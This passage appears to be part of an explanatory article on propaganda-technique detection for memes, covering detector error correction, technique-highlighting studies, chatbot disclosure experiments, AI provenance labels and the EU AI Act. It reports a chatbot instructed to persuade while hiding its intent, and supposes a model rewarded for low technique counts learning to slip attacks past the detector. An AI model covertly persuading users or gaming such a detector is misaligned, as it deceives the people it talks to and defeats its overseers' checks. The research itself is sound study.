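flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

which gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

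In the example, the detector flags 10.7% of the memes. The formula gives (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.01, the correct 1%, even though 93% of the flags are wrong.

This correction only works if the researcher knows the error rates well. If the real false-positive rate were 9%, the detector would flag 9.7% of the memes, and a researcher who assumed 10% would get an impossible estimate of −0.4%. The same mistake matters much less for a common technique. If half the memes used it, the estimate would be 49%. The correction is therefore better suited to smears than to bandwagon. Researchers also need to measure the error rates on a hand-labelled sample from the campaign, since a detector may make different errors on AI-generated pictures.

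*Prta* (2020), a system that Da San Martino and colleagues built, compares how often news outlets use each technique. One example compares the BBC's coverage of gun control with Fox News's. Another shows that Fox News used a similar mix of techniques in its coverage of gun control and the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The developers say that this could be a coincidence or a consistent style. The software might also be reacting to wording typical of the outlet.

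Labels can also help people search a large collection. A fact-checker looking for invented endorsements could start with the memes labelled appeal to authority. Checking a wrongly labelled meme would take a few seconds and wouldn't affect the person who made it. *Prta* also has a slider that hides lower-confidence labels, so users can choose between seeing more examples and seeing fewer mistakes. Anyone studying an AI-assisted campaign would still have to record invented scenes and reworded copies separately, because no technique label covers them.

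### Testing and training generative models

Developers testing their own model know what they asked it to write, so they don't have to guess the user's intent. They can give two versions of the model the same instructions and compare how many propaganda techniques each one uses. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt did this with Llama 3.1 and found that retraining sharply reduced its use of these techniques.

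If a developer rewarded a model directly for a low count, the model might learn to make the same attacks in ways that the detector misses. For example, a meme generator could move an accusation from the caption into the picture, which would lower the count from a detector that reads only the text.

A text with few techniques can also be very persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a particular policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. People who saw no warning moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. None of the technique lists has a label for facts and evidence, so a developer who only counted techniques could overlook such a chatbot. Developers would also need to measure how much a model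 changes people's minds and check whether what it writes is true.

The lists can also help people produce propaganda. *PropaInsight* (2024) includes a prompt for making a language model rewrite a news article to serve a chosen intent, using techniques from the list. The prompt defines the task with examples and includes an instruction not to invent facts. Researchers can use the resulting articles as synthetic examples of propaganda, but a propagandist could use a very similar prompt. The lists have been public for decades, so they can't be kept secret.

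### Showing readers the techniques

*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that names the propaganda techniques in news articles. The reader selects text, and GPT-4o highlights any of 14 techniques it finds there.

Researchers divided 506 people into five groups. One group read an article without any help, and another read the same article after an overview of the techniques. The other three groups first used the extension on a different article. It gave one group explanations of the techniques, another background facts, and the third both. These three groups then read the same article as the first two, without the extension.

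While using the extension, people reported thinking more critically than the group without help. The difference was about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistics. Some of it may be due to the articles, since the groups were reading different ones at that point. When everyone read the same article without the extension, the groups didn't differ significantly. A week later, only one of the ten comparisons between groups was significant, which could easily be chance.

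People who used the extension also felt more aware of propaganda, but they were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. Highlighting could do some harm if it makes readers more confident without making them more accurate, especially when the software highlights the wrong passage.

The extension comments on an article as people read it, and Hoferer and colleagues think people relied on it as a "crutch". They contrast it with inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation so they can resist it later. They cite earlier research in which short videos used stories and images to teach techniques in advance and made people more resistant to manipulation on social media. They also cite work suggesting that people may need repeated lessons.

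The experiment doesn't show whether highlighting makes readers distrust honest articles. The best evidence on that still comes from *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, where a lesson on persuasion strategies didn't make people doubt true claims.

Researchers don't seem to have tested technique labels on memes in this way. The results for news may not carry over, because people scroll past a meme in seconds and are unlikely to stop and ask for an analysis. A label that appears automatically would avoid that problem but would also show every false alarm to everyone.

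### Telling people what a message is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested the effect of telling people what a chatbot had been instructed to do. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label, based on the EU's design, stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to hide its goal.

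| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, but the instructions cut the effect by about half. People who saw them also argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

This is encouraging for technique labels because the notice described the chatbot's method. But it also revealed the goal and the secrecy, and the experiment can't show which part mattered. The researchers also knew the notice was correct because they had written the chatbot's instructions, whereas a detector has to infer the technique from the finished meme and usually can't tell what its maker wanted.

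The notice may also make people resist good arguments. The researchers tested it on a chatbot that was supposed to use facts and evidence, and they point out that such notices could make governments less able to inform people. A health agency that openly says it wants to persuade people to get vaccinated might persuade fewer of them.

### Labels that say where a meme came from

Technique labels describe how a meme persuades people, unlike provenance labels, which describe how someone made it. A provenance label can be a watermark, which is a signal in the image that software can detect. It can also be a set of content credentials, a signed record attached to the file that shows how someone created and edited the image. Platforms can also display a visible tag such as "made with AI".

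The two kinds of label can complement each other. On the invented picture of the mayor asleep in a boat, "Smears" indicates that the meme attacks someone, and "AI-generated" indicates that the picture is not a photograph. A real photograph with a dishonest caption would correctly have no AI label, so only the technique label could warn readers.

AI labels seem to have some effect when a fake picture serves as evidence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. Labeling an image only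 as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

*It Works When It Works* reports two experiments with political images in which AI labels changed people's beliefs about who or what had made an image, but not how true they thought it was. Stronger wording worked better, but someone has to decide that an image is misleading before using it. Every image in the experiments was misleading, so the results don't show what effect the labels would have on honest AI-generated images.

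AI labels do little when a message persuades through argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling people that the author was an AI model rather than a human expert made no significant difference. This makes sense because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

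A label is also unlikely to help if people already know AI was involved. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot, even without a label. Viewers of a Lego-style war video would probably learn equally little from a label.

People can also mistake a real picture for an AI-generated one. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Believing that the image was AI-generated reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when it was a real photograph. Labels did little to correct these beliefs.

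### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some provenance labels since 2 August 2026. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but left the substance of the labelling duties unchanged.

Two of the duties matter most for memes. Companies that provide image generators must mark the images in a form that software can detect. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must also add a label that people can see without special software.

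The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain that content counts as a deep fake if it resembles real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, whether or not its maker meant to deceive anyone. The realistic picture of the mayor in the boat would qualify, but a toy-brick version probably wouldn't.

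Satirical deep fakes need a label too, but it can be less intrusive so that it doesn't spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident to the audience; if that is unclear, the normal rule applies. The European Commission gives the example of an image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy. The mayor's meme, with its calm caption "The mayor on Tuesday", would probably need the normal label. Deciding which rule applies requires judging irony, which is difficult for annotators and detectors.

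The duties under Article 50 leave large gaps for propaganda. People who post deep fakes on social media in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them. Platforms that only host other people's images have no duties under the article, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. A foreign campaign must label deep fakes it expects to reach people in the EU, but an anonymous operator has little reason to comply and may use a generator that adds no marks.

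A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real, but some people may take it as a sign of authenticity. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found in a German experiment with Instagram-style posts that seeing labelled images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large as the label's direct effect, and *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it. If it is real, labels on honest creators' images could make unlabelled propaganda a little more believable.
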